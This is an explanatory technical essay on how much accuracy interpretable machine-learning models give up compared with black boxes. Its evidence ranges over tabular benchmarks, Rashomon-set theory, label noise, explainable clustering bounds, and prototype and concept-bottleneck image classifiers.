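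The loss in accuracy from requiring a readable model can depend on whether pairs of columns count as readable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared several models on six tables, including hourly bike rentals (17,379 rows, 13 columns) and a health survey for predicting diabetes (70,692 rows, 21 columns). Error for bikes is measured as root-mean-square error, a typical miss in bikes per hour that gives extra weight to large misses.

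| Model | What a reader inspects for bikes | Bike error (lower is better) | Diabetes AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 13 weights | 141.9 | 0.825 |
| EBM without pairs | 13 curves | 99.8 | 0.829 |
| BAM | 15 simple maps | 66.0 | 0.824 |
| EBM with pairs | 13 curves, up to 65 heat maps | 49.4 | 0.831 |
| Neural network | (black box) | 56.1 | 0.824 |
| XGBoost | (black box) | 40.6 | 0.823 |

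On the bike data, allowing pairs halves the EBM's error. The hour of the day explains much of this. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a model of the same data in which 8 a.m. adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. An additive model has a single curve for the hour. If five days in seven are working days, the average effect at 8 a.m. is

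(5 × 246 − 2 × 122) / 7 ≈ 141,

which is 105 too low for commuters and 263 too high for a Sunday. The column for working days can't repair this, because it moves all 24 hours up or down by the same amount. A heat map of hour against working day solves the problem at once.

Adding pairs closes about 85% of the gap between the plain EBM and XGBoost, but leaves the EBM's error 22% higher than XGBoost's. There was no gap to close on the diabetes data, where even logistic regression did as well as the black boxes. Adding pairs there raised the AUC by 0.002, no more than the typical variation between test splits. Survey answers leave a lot of uncertainty about whether a person has diabetes, and on noisy problems like this one many different models do about equally well.

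Koike did not tune the comparison models. XGBoost ran on its default settings, as did the EBM apart from whether it included pairs, and the neural network had one fixed design. Tuning might widen XGBoost's lead on bikes and might erase the readable models' small lead on diabetes. The table is therefore better evidence for the effect of pairs, since the same method ran with and without them, than for the exact gap between the readable models and the best black box.

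Other tables show a similar contrast. In *Interpretability-by-Design*, again without tuning, XGBoost beat the EBM without pairwise interactions on 12 of 14 tables where the task was to predict a quantity, but on only 5 of 10 where it was to predict a category. Finding no trade-off on yes-or-no decisions therefore doesn't establish that there is none for forecasts of demand or price.

The literature routinely calls the EBM a glass box, but its good result on bikes also comes with a loss of readability. Its default setting allows five pairs per column, hence up to 65 heat maps, and anyone who wants the full effect of the hour has to combine the hour's curve with every map that includes the hour. *Interpretability-by-Design* asked 25 people, about half of them experienced in machine learning, how predicted rentals change as the hour changes. With a curve and heat maps, participants answered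 only 34% of the questions correctly, and expertise did not help. They got 54% right with a different display, which has one curve for working days and another for days off. Everyone saw the two displays in the same order, so practice may account for part of the difference.

Koike's own model, BAM, is meant to make the pairs easier to read. Each component is a single hill or valley over two columns chosen during training, and the prediction is the sum of 15 components. Its error on bike rentals is 66.0, about a third higher than that of the EBM with pairs. The accuracy lost on this dataset therefore depends on how complex a model the reader can follow. The loss is large if the reader is limited to 13 separate curves, moderate with 15 simple maps, and fairly small if the reader can really use dozens of irregular maps.

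### Have foundation models reopened the gap?

XGBoost may no longer be the right baseline. A *tabular foundation model* is a large neural network pretrained on many other tables. The best-known family, TabPFN, learned from artificial tables. Such a model takes in the user's labelled rows along with a new row and makes a prediction for the new row without a separate round of training. Nobody can follow how it reaches that prediction. The 2025 version, TabPFN-2, handled up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, and its successor, TabPFN-2.5, handled up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. The technical report *TabPFN-3* followed in May 2026.

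Erickson and colleagues found in 2025 that tabular foundation models were strong on small tables, and the models have improved since. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, by mindfulmodeler, reports that the newest ones win on about 83% of the 189 classification tasks in the TabBench V2 benchmark. Boosted trees still tend to win on yes-or-no tasks with more than about 44,000 rows, and on smaller tables with many categorical columns. The benchmark did not include even logistic regression, so it shows that the best black box has changed but not how far behind the readable models are.

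*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ranked six models, including readable ones, on predicting a quantity from small tables with fewer than 2,000 rows and 10 columns. The average rank was 1.63 for TabPFN-2, 2.26 for an EBM with four interactions, 3.30 for XGBoost, 4.33 for linear regression and 4.78 for a decision tree. The EBM, which is readable, did worse than TabPFN-2 but better than XGBoost, so a researcher who had used only XGBoost as the baseline would have reported no loss from readability, and might even have called it an advantage.

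Foundation models have therefore reopened a gap, at least on small tables of this kind. Its size is unclear, because win rates, ranks and Elo ratings do not show how much better the winning model is. The older results also need rechecking, because Kruschel and colleagues finished their comparison before TabPFN-2 came out, and the comparison in which a readable model matched XGBoost on FICO's loan data dates from 2021. The FICO table is close to the size TabPFN-2 was built for. The noise in loan data makes a large gap unlikely, but someone would have to test TabPFN-2 on that table to know.

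A bank can't yet tell from the properties of its table whether a foundation model will do better on it. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) examined hundreds of measurable properties of the 51 tables in Erickson and colleagues' benchmark, such as size, missing values and overlap between columns. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that only one property, a measure of how unevenly information is spread across the columns, was reliably associated with the performance gap between foundation models and other models. When they used it to predict the winner on a table they had held back, they did no better than by always choosing the type of model that wins more often. They could have missed real patterns with only 51 tables, but for now the practical advice is to run both kinds of model on the data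 in question.

### Using a black box to build a better readable model

A more capable black box can also improve the readable model. Jia and colleagues' method, TabDistill, uses TabPFN to choose which columns an EBM should consider together. They give TabPFN the table, then hide different sets of columns in each row and record how the prediction changes. This reveals groups of columns whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. They count how often each group appears and give the most frequent ones to the EBM, which then learns its own curves from the original data.

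The EBM uses only this list of groups from TabPFN. Its curves and maps are still the complete calculation, so the method avoids the main fault of after-the-fact explanations. Jia and colleagues tested it on 79 small tables, allowing between one and eight groups, and ranked nine ways of choosing them. TabDistill had an average rank of 3.52 for predicting quantities and 3.05 for categories, compared with 4.64 and 3.81 for the EBM's usual way of choosing pairs. The choice mattered most when the EBM could have only a few groups, which is when the model is easiest to read. However, some of TabDistill's groups contain three columns, which no single heat map can show. The EBM that ranked behind TabPFN at 2.26 was already using TabDistill's groups, so the method narrows the gap with TabPFN but doesn't close it.

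The conditional curves in the user study come from a similar procedure, called CALM. It trains a black box (XGBoost by default, though TabPFN would work) and uses it to find conditions, such as "on working days", under which each column has a simple effect. It then fits a separate curve for each condition. On bike rentals, this recovered 83% of the improvement that heat maps bring. Across the tables where XGBoost beat the plain EBM at predicting quantities, CALM typically closed 17% of the gap with one condition per curve, 37% with up to two and 49% with up to three. Each step roughly doubled the number of interactions a reader has to track.

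Heile and colleagues' *Multistage Defer Trees* keep the black box but use it only for hard cases. The first stage is a sparse tree in which some end points give an answer and others pass the case on. A second small tree handles those cases and may pass some of them on again. Any cases left after the last tree go to a black box such as XGBoost. One of their models for the bike data has two trees with 13 end points in total.

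Training minimises

τ × (number of splits) + (number of errors) + η × (number of cases sent to the black box),

where η is the price of giving up a readable answer. It follows that an end point should defer when the tree's error rate there exceeds the black box's by more than η. Say η is 0.05. If the tree would be wrong on 12% of the cases at an end point and XGBoost on 4%, the tree passes them on. If XGBoost would be wrong on 9%, the tree keeps them, because 3 points of accuracy are not worth losing the explanation.

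The rule can fail when the black box has memorised chance patterns in part of the training data, because it then looks very accurate there and the trees defer those cases to it. In tests with a single tree, the black box's error rate on deferred cases could be more than ten times the tree's error rate on the cases it kept. Some of that gap is expected because the deferred cases are the hard ones. To reduce the memorising, Heile and colleagues retrain the black box at each stage on all the data, giving cases less weight the further they are from the deferred region.

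| Table | Single sparse tree | Defer trees, at most 25% of cases to XGBoost | XGBoost for every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO loans | 70.5% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
| California housing | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Spam e-mail | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Wine quality | 83.4% | 87.9% | 88.6% |

On wine quality, sending at most a quarter of the cases to XGBoost recovers most of a 5-point gap. The gap on the loan data was small, so a bank would do better to keep the single tree. When Heile and colleagues allowed about 40% of cases to go to the black box, the system came within 2% of XGBoost's accuracy on all 25 tables. None of the earlier deferral methods they tested did this without deferring most cases.

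These accuracy figures don't show who would go without a readable decision. Most loan applicants would get a decision they could trace through a handful of questions, but the minority who are hardest to judge would get one from a black box. Anyone can at least read from the trees which kinds of case go to the black box. A bank could send those cases to a loan officer instead, or replace XGBoost in the last stage with an EBM. With the EBM, every applicant would have a calculation to inspect, and the bank would lose accuracy only where the EBM is less accurate than XGBoost on the hard cases.

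## Why noisy problems make the cost small

Readable models predicted loan defaults and diabetes nearly as well as black boxes, but plain curves did much worse on bike rentals. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) expected readable models to be less accurate in general. He counted "the conflict between simplicity and accuracy", which he called "Occam", among the main lessons of machine learning. His example was linear regression, which is fairly easy to interpret but usually less accurate than a neural network.

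Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replied that the conflict exists only for some problems, and that Breiman saw it partly because he had a narrow idea of simplicity. As far as she can tell, he counted only linear models and the trees built by CART, his own 1984 method, as simple. The risk that a person reoffends falls with age and then levels off. A linear model can't follow that curve because it changes the predicted risk by the same amount for every year of age, but a generalized additive model can, and it still fits on a page. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, but the B reflected how CART searches for a tree rather than a limit of trees themselves.

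Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac (now FICO), disagreed with Breiman at the time. He wrote in a published comment that all his models with 27 to 36 inputs did equally well on test cases. His scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman called the scorecard an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm. She explains this with another idea from Breiman's paper, the *Rashomon effect*, which is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well.

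### Why a large set of good models tends to include a simple one

Let F be all the models under consideration, L̂(f) the share of training cases that model f gets wrong, and f̂ the model with the lowest share. For a chosen margin θ,

Rashomon set = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

Rashomon ratio = (number of models in the Rashomon set) / (number of models in F).

Suppose F holds a million trees, the best one misclassifies 27% of the training cases, and θ is 0.01. If 500 trees misclassify at most 28%, those 500 are the Rashomon set and the ratio is 0.0005. For models with continuous parameters, the ratio uses volumes instead of counts.

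Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, proved that a large Rashomon set contains simple models if two assumptions hold. The first is that every good model in F is within a distance δ of some model in a simpler class G inside F, where distance measures how much the outputs of two models differ. The second is that the penalty for errors changes smoothly, so that models with similar outputs get similar scores. Each ball of radius δ inside the Rashomon set then contains at least one model from G, so the set contains at least as many simple models as the number of separate balls that fit inside it.

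The size of the Rashomon set therefore determines how closely G must approximate F. The larger the ball that fits inside the set, the coarser G can be.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption about approximation, which is hard to check. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) defend it by pointing out that a single, deeper tree can reproduce any boosted model exactly, and that shallow trees approximate deep ones. But the exact copy may be far too deep to read, and how well a shallow tree approximates it depends on the data. Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that most of their conditions are not simple to verify in practice.

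They also work through an artificial case in which G is a random sample from F. If 1% of 100,000 models are good, a sample of 526 will almost certainly include a good one. If only 0.1% are good, the sample has to be about ten times as large. Ratios on real data are far smaller. On 38 public data sets, they sampled 250,000 trees of depth seven for each split of the data and counted those within 5 percentage points of the best error. The ratios they call large were around 10⁻³⁷ per cent, or one tree in 10³⁹. The random-sample case therefore illustrates the idea, but the conclusion for real data depends on sets of simple models being much more likely to include a good one than random samples are.

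The same experiment offers some evidence that they are. On every data set with a large ratio, five standard methods, from logistic regression to boosted trees, had similar accuracy, within about 5 points of each other. That is a loose definition of "similar", since a bank might well refuse to give up 5 points of accuracy.

### From noisy labels to simpler models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes large Rashomon sets to noise, such as a later job loss that can't be predicted from the borrower's record. The paper models noise by flipping each label (the recorded outcome) with probability ρ, and traces the effects in four steps.

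**Noise makes a model's errors more variable.** If a model errs on a share e of cases before the flips, it errs afterwards on

e′ = e + ρ(1 − 2e).

With e = 10% and ρ = 20%, the new error is 26%. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result is e(1 − e), so it rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.

**More variable errors make training results less reliable.** Let L(f) be a model's error on new cases. With probability at least 1 − α, every model whose true error is close to the best satisfies

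L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ (2/3n) log(N/α) + √((2σ²/n) log(N/α)),

where n is the number of training cases, N the number of such models and σ² their largest variance. In the example, the square-root term grows by about 46% if N stays the same.

**Analysts respond to noise by choosing a simpler model class.** They notice overfitting through *cross-validation*, repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real data sets and used cross-validation to choose the depth of CART decision trees. As noise increased, the gap between training and test accuracy widened and the best depth fell. The best number of trees in boosted models also fell.

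**Simpler classes contain a larger fraction of good models.** When trees may grow one level deeper, the number of bad trees increases faster than the number of good ones. Semenova and colleagues prove this under assumptions about the quality of the inputs and the end points. They also computed the fraction of good models on 19 data sets, for trees of depth one to seven or for linear models with one to four inputs, and it fell as the models grew more complex. The packing argument suggests that when a larger fraction of a class is good, an even simpler class may contain a good model.

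In another experiment, researchers considered only sparse trees of depth four and flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 data sets. On average, this increased the number of trees in the Rashomon set, the set of trees that perform nearly as well as the best one. Data sets that were hard to predict even before the flipping, such as FICO's loans and the COMPAS records, had more of these trees than clean data sets.

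The formula for e′ gives a more direct reason for a small cost. Flipping labels multiplies the gap between two models' error rates by (1 − 2ρ). If a black box errs on 10% of cases and a readable model on 15%, flipping 20% of the labels raises those rates to 26% and 29%, which narrows the gap from 5 points to 3. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of labels in real data sets are noisy. If the flips were uniform, a 5-point gap would shrink to 4.2 points at the low end of that range and to about 1.2 at the high end.

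The source of the noise determines whether the smaller gap is the real one. If the noise comes from borrowers' luck, no model could have predicted those outcomes, and the bank loses only 3 points by using the readable model. If clerks recorded 20% of the outcomes wrongly, the readable model makes the bank's decisions 5 points worse, but the measured loss is only 3. A developer who finds a small gap on badly recorded data should correct a sample of the labels and measure again.

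The four-step path also has limits. Semenova and colleagues say that experiments support the link between noise and large Rashomon sets more than theorems do. The second and third steps depend on overfitting, which weakens as the number of samples grows, so they may not apply to very large data sets. Simpler models are also not always readable, since a boosted model with fewer trees can still be a black box.

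### Finding the simple model and reading it

After proving that a good simple model exists, researchers still have to find it. Finding the best sparse tree or whole-number scorecard can be *NP-hard*, meaning no known method is fast on every data set. In practice the search is often quick. Rudin and colleagues report that, on FICO's data, one program took 8.1 seconds to find a tree with seven end points and about 72% accuracy, and another took 3.15 seconds to find an additive model of similar accuracy. CART, by contrast, rarely produces a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many attempts on different samples of the data.

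Some programs list the whole Rashomon set. This takes much longer than finding one model, but it usually finishes within minutes for problems of reasonable size. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) presents a more efficient method for trees. With the full list, people who know the field can choose a model that makes sense to them without running a new search each time they object to one. For COMPAS, one list contains 1,365 trees.

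This choice is necessary because "simple" has a technical meaning in the theorems: a simple class has fewer members or is less able to fit arbitrary patterns. In the artificial case above, the "simple" class is 526 models picked at random, and there is no reason to expect that anyone could read them.

The theory suggests an easy check before a difficult search. Rudin and colleagues recommend running several black-box models first and then trying to match their accuracy with a modern readable method. If very different methods perform alike, the Rashomon set may be large and the search is more likely to succeed. This is only a hint, because Semenova, Rudin and Parr also found data sets where all the methods did well and the measured Rashomon ratio was small.

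### Where labels are nearly certain

Noise does much less to narrow the gap between models in object recognition, because the right label for a photograph of a chair is "chair" every time. With ρ = 0, the factor (1 − 2ρ) is 1, so the gap does not shrink. When a complicated rule determines every label, the Rashomon set can be extremely small. Rudin puts computer vision and language in this category, and thinks this is why very complex neural networks dominate both.

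Requiring readability doesn't necessarily reduce performance much, even when the data has little noise. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has almost no noise, yet nearly every method does well on it. Rudin and colleagues attribute this to the large distances between the classes, which allow many different boundaries to separate them.

Noise alone doesn't make the cost small. Predicting the next word is a noisy problem, because several words could plausibly come next in most sentences. Large neural networks are still far better at it than any short formula, because no short formula comes close to approximating them. Rudin requires both enough noise and a simpler class of models that represents the complex class well enough. Her remark that complex neural networks can't make a dent in many noisy problems is a stronger claim. Noise limits how accurate any model can be, but it doesn't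 ensure that today's readable models have reached that limit, and foundation models have since outranked them on small tabular datasets.

### Clustering, where the price is a theorem

The noise argument also fails when a readable model has to copy a particular complex one, because the labels are then the complex model's outputs, which contain no noise. Rudin and colleagues accept that this case generally involves a trade-off. Mathematicians have worked out how bad the trade-off can get in clustering, a closely related problem.

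*Clustering* means sorting cases into k groups without any labels, as when a shop sorts its customers into ten types. The *k-medians* method gives each group a centre and minimises the total distance from the cases to their centres, where distance is the sum of the differences in each column. The boundaries of the best groups may mix many columns. An *explainable* clustering instead uses a tree with k end points, one per group, in which each question compares one column with a threshold. Such a tree uses at most k − 1 columns. The *price of explainability* is the largest possible value, over all data sets, of

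(total distance with the best tree) / (total distance with the best grouping).

Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that for k-medians the price is at most

1 + H(k−1), where H(k−1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k−1).

The proof concerns a simple method called Random Thresholds. The method starts from the best grouping and repeatedly picks a column and a threshold at random. It keeps a cut only if the cut separates centres that are still together, and it stops when every centre has its own end point.

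For k = 2, the formula gives 1 + 1 = 2, and one case is enough to see why. Put the case at zero, its own centre at distance 1 along one column, and the other centre at distance D along another column. The chance that a random cut separates the case from a centre is proportional to that centre's distance. With probability 1/(D + 1), the cut separates the case from its own centre, and the case ends up in the other group at distance D. Otherwise it stays at distance 1. Its expected distance is

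D × 1/(D + 1) + 1 × D/(D + 1) = 2D/(D + 1),

which is 1.8 for D = 9 and approaches 2 as D grows.

For k = 10, there can be nine distant centres. While j of them remain, the next cut removes the case's own centre with probability of about 1/(jD), at a loss of about D, so each stage adds about 1/j. The total is

1 + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9) ≈ 3.83.

A shop with ten types of customer can thus always find a tree whose total distance is at most 3.83 times the best possible.

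The worst-case factor for Random Thresholds is exactly 1 + H(k−1), but the best tree's may be lower. Gupta and colleagues prove that some data sets force even the best tree to a factor of at least (1 − o(1)) ln k, where o(1) vanishes as k grows. Both bounds grow like ln k, so no method can do much better in the worst case when there are many groups, although another method might beat 3.83 for ten groups.

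The lower bound comes from an example with one centre at zero and one case at distance 1 from it along each column. The other centres are far away, placed so that the tree needs many different columns to separate them all from zero. Each column the tree uses separates one nearby case from the centre at zero and assigns it to a distant centre.

*k-means*, the more common method, minimises squared distances, and requiring the grouping to be explainable can increase their total by a much larger factor. Gupta and colleagues show that in the worst case this factor lies between a constant times k and a constant times k ln ln k. *SpEx* (2025) still gives these as the best known bounds. It also mentions richer trees that can reproduce any k-means grouping exactly, though they are arguably harder to understand.

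A good tree may also be hard to find. Unless P = NP, no fast method can always get within a factor of about ½ ln k of the best one, even on data where a good tree exists. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports that an AI research agent proved that a method without randomness can achieve the 1 + H(k−1) guarantee when either the number of groups or the number of columns is fixed.

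These are worst cases, and the price can be much lower on ordinary data. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) considers data in which each group scatters around its own centre and extreme values are rare. If the groups are far enough apart relative to their spread, the price is close to 1 even when there are many groups. Random scatter raises the price in clustering by pushing cases across the tree's straight boundaries, whereas in prediction it hides the differences between a simple model and a complex one.

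## Image classifiers that must reason through prototypes or named concepts

Rudin and colleagues claimed in 2021 that interpretable networks for computer vision need not lose accuracy, even on the most challenging benchmarks. Photographs look like a hard case for readable models because their labels contain little noise and even a short formula over individual pixels would mean nothing to a person. For images, Rudin and colleagues required only that people could see what the network's intermediate steps represent, not that they could follow the whole calculation. The work they cited includes a network that compares parts of a picture with stored examples, and another that predicts named features before it picks a label.

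### Comparing parts of a photograph with stored examples

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network called ProtoPNet that identifies a bird in four steps.

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 patches and describes each patch with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
2. ProtoPNet compares every patch with its *prototypes*, which are lists of numbers of the same length. It has ten prototypes per species, so 2,000 for 200 species.
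3. For each prototype, it takes the closest patch and converts the squared distance d² into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
4. A linear layer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up a total for each species. The highest total wins.

In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the bird's head scored 3.954 for similarity to a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for similarity to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. Working backwards through the similarity formula gives squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

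Training has three stages. The first adjusts the image network and the prototypes together, so that patches end up close to a prototype of the right species and far from those of other species. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species. This makes the model readable, because every prototype now has a picture the reader can look at. The third stage adjusts the weights in the linear layer and pushes negative ones towards zero, so that the model relies less on reasoning such as "this is a gull because it doesn't look like a crow".

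A person can therefore look at the matched pictures and check the addition, but can't see why the network that turns patches into numbers places two patches close together.

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They built it on six image networks and compared each version with the same network without prototypes. The difference in accuracy ranged from 2.9 percentage points better to 3.5 points worse, and ProtoPNet was less accurate on four of the six. The best plain network got 82.3% right, and the best single ProtoPNet got 80.2%. Adding the species scores from three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but a reader then has 30 prototypes per species to look at. The matching baseline would be three plain networks combined in the same way.

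### Predicting named concepts first

A *concept bottleneck model* predicts features that people have named, such as wing colour or a bone spur, and then predicts the label from those features alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as

ŷ = f(g(x)),

where x is the image, g predicts a value for each concept, and f turns those values into the label ŷ. Since f never sees the image, a person can correct it through the concepts. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the X-ray can change that one value and get a new prediction.

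There are three usual ways to train g and f.

- *Independent* training fits g to the concept labels and fits f to the true concept values. In use, f receives g's predictions instead, including mistakes it never met in training. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this mismatch as the method's main weakness.
- *Sequential* training fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions, so f can learn which concepts g predicts badly.
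- *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising (label error) + λ × (concept error). With a small λ, training can bend the concepts towards whatever helps predict the label. With λ = 0, the result is an ordinary black box.

Koh and colleagues tried all three on CUB, with 112 yes-or-no attributes, and on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten clinical concepts and a grade for arthritis severity.

| Model | Knee X-rays: root-mean-square error in grade | Birds: share misidentified |
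|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Black box | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Black box that also learns the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The last row is the fairer baseline, because the bottleneck models learned from concept labels that the plain black box did not have. Compared with that baseline, the bottleneck ties on knees instead of leading, and the joint model's loss on birds grows from 2.4 points to 3.7. The joint model's result on birds depends on a λ of only 0.01. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used the same value and warned that results depend heavily on λ.

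The knee task suits a concept bottleneck unusually well because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade, so the concepts contain most of what the model needs. The CUB bird task is a weaker fit because species are not defined by the dataset's 112 attributes.

### Results with modern encoders

Most recent image classifiers start from an *encoder*, a large pretrained network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. Developers often leave the encoder unchanged and train only a small model on top. The natural baseline is then a *linear probe*, a linear classifier that uses the same encoder's numbers without concepts.

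A bottleneck and a black box need to be compared using the same encoder because encoders have improved so much. Koh and colleagues' black box got 82.5% of the birds right in 2020, while *DINOv3* (2025) reports 92.4% for a linear probe. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.7% for a concept bottleneck. That is higher than the 2020 black box and almost six points below DINOv3, but the bottleneck used a much smaller encoder, so neither difference shows how much accuracy the bottleneck itself loses.

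Tapli and colleagues also ran same-encoder comparisons with concepts suggested by a language model. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) added concepts to CLIP, an encoder trained on pictures and their captions, and let only five concepts count towards each score. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) used a method closer to prototypes. Its model divides a picture among at most 16 parts, chosen from a dictionary of 1,024 that it learned without names or labels. It gives each part a code for its appearance (the type of a wheel, for example), and a small network then rebuilds the encoder's description of the picture from the parts, their positions and their codes.

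| Pictures | Encoder | What the reader sees | Linear probe | Readable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds of object (ImageNet-100) | Perception Encoder | Named concepts (Tapli and colleagues) | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| 365 kinds of scene (Places365) | ResNet-50 | Named concepts (Tapli and colleagues) | 47.3% | 35.4% |
| 1,000 kinds of object (ImageNet) | CLIP | Five named concepts (Shi and colleagues) | 83.9% | 81.9% |
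| 200 bird species (CUB) | CLIP | Five named concepts (Shi and colleagues) | 84.5% | 75.0% |
| 1,000 kinds of object (ImageNet) | DINOv2 | Up to 16 unnamed parts (Pardyl and colleagues) | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| 365 kinds of scene (Places365) | DINOv2 | Up to 16 unnamed parts (Pardyl and colleagues) | 55.4% | 55.3% |
| 200 bird species (CUB) | DINOv2 | Up to 16 unnamed parts (Pardyl and colleagues) | 90.4% | 89.4% |

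The accuracy loss on ImageNet-100 is under half a point, although the list has 4,751 concepts for only 100 kinds of object. On Places365, a large and varied collection of scenes, accuracy falls 12 points with named concepts but hardly at all with unnamed parts. Some of that contrast may come from the older ResNet-50 encoder. Tapli and colleagues reached 54.6% on Places365 with the newer Perception Encoder, but without a linear probe on that encoder, we can't tell whether the gap closed.

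Accuracy also depends on the kind of description. When Pardyl and colleagues removed the appearance codes and kept only the parts, accuracy fell by 12.2 points. Much of the information their model uses about a picture is therefore in codes that have no names, and a reader has to guess what they mean from examples.

Models with modern encoders still lose accuracy when they must reason through general concepts. Shi and colleagues trained a version of their model on captioned web images, using a general vocabulary of 15,000 concepts, and tested it without further training. It scored 66.1% on ImageNet, compared with 75.3% for CLIP used the same way. On birds, it scored 36.3%, compared with 62.3% for CLIP.

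Other prototype designs also do well with modern encoders. In Pardyl and colleagues' tests with DINOv2, PIP-Net classified 88.9% of the birds correctly and ProtoQuant 84.9%. Both were more accurate than any single ProtoPNet in 2018, but less accurate than the linear probe, at 90.4%.

### Missing, scarce and mislabelled concepts

Suppose a collection has 50 photographs of crows, 30 of ravens and 20 of gulls, and the concept list asks only whether the wings are black and whether the beak is black. Crows and ravens get "yes" to both and gulls get "no" to both. Even if g answers every question correctly, f receives identical inputs for crows and ravens. The best it can do is call every black bird a crow, which is right for 50 crows and 20 gulls. Accuracy can't exceed 70%, however long anyone trains the model. In general, the ceiling is

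Σ over concept lists c of max over labels y of P(c, y),

where P(c, y) is the share of pictures with concept list c and label y. Adding one more concept, a wedge-shaped tail, would separate the ravens and lift the ceiling to 100%.

Shi and colleagues think missing concepts of this sort partly explain their model's poor result on birds, because a general vocabulary contains few of the details that separate bird species. The attributes in CUB also fall short. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) gave classifiers only the attributes that human annotators had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds. A classifier using CUB's attributes could still score higher, because the annotations, made by one crowd worker per photograph, contain mistakes, and because yes-or-no labels don't record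 the degree to which a bird shows a feature.

Using too few concepts limits accuracy in the same way. Seven yes-or-no concepts allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so with 200 equally common species, at most 128/200 = 64% of answers can be right. Eight concepts allow 256 combinations, which is enough only if every species has a different one. Shi and colleagues' limit of five concepts per prediction is looser, because the five can differ between predictions. It lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, and by 9.5 points on birds.

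When the number of concepts is limited, accuracy varies widely by method. Shi and colleagues compared five methods on ImageNet, using the same older version of CLIP and five concepts, and accuracy ranged from 3.8% to 70.5%. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype research, lists the right number of prototypes as an open question, because fewer prototypes are easier to read but models with more are usually more accurate.

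Errors in the concept labels can greatly reduce a readable model's accuracy. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped some of CUB's concept labels at random before training. Flipping 10% reduced accuracy by 16.6 points, and flipping 30% reduced it by 51. On a collection of animal photographs, flipping 30% reduced accuracy by only 9.4 points. Wrong species labels did much less harm than wrong concept labels. Noise in the concepts widens the accuracy gap between a readable model and a black box because only the readable model bases its predictions on them, whereas noise in the outcome narrows the gap.

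Small concept errors add up. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, illustrate this with a model that checks completed Sudoku boards. A board is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are correct. If the model misjudges each of them independently with probability ε, it rejects a valid board with probability

1 − (1 − ε)²⁷,

which is about 24% when ε is just 1%. Bird identification is less brittle, because one wrong attribute rarely settles the species. Even so, when Park and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, the accuracy of the concepts fell from 96.5% to 85.4% while the accuracy of the species fell from 74.3% to 4.0%. About a quarter of the concepts suffered most of the damage, and for 189 of the 200 species these included all five of the most influential ones.

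A training method that looks for model weights where small changes do little harm recovered about 4 points of accuracy when 20% of the labels were wrong. It needs more computing power because it calculates two gradients at each step instead of one.

Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on concept models published since 2020, and 72 of them used CUB, whose concept labels are noisy, incomplete and partly subjective. A performance gap measured on CUB therefore reflects these labeling flaws as well as the model's design.

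### When the gap vanishes for the wrong reason

In the crow and raven example, a model can exceed the 70% ceiling if it passes on a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, as most bottleneck models do. If g gives crows 0.97 for "black wings" and ravens 0.91, f can tell them apart by putting a threshold between the two scores. The reader sees black wings in both cases and doesn't know that the small difference in score decided the species. This problem is called *concept leakage* because the scores carry information about the label that the names of the concepts don't express.

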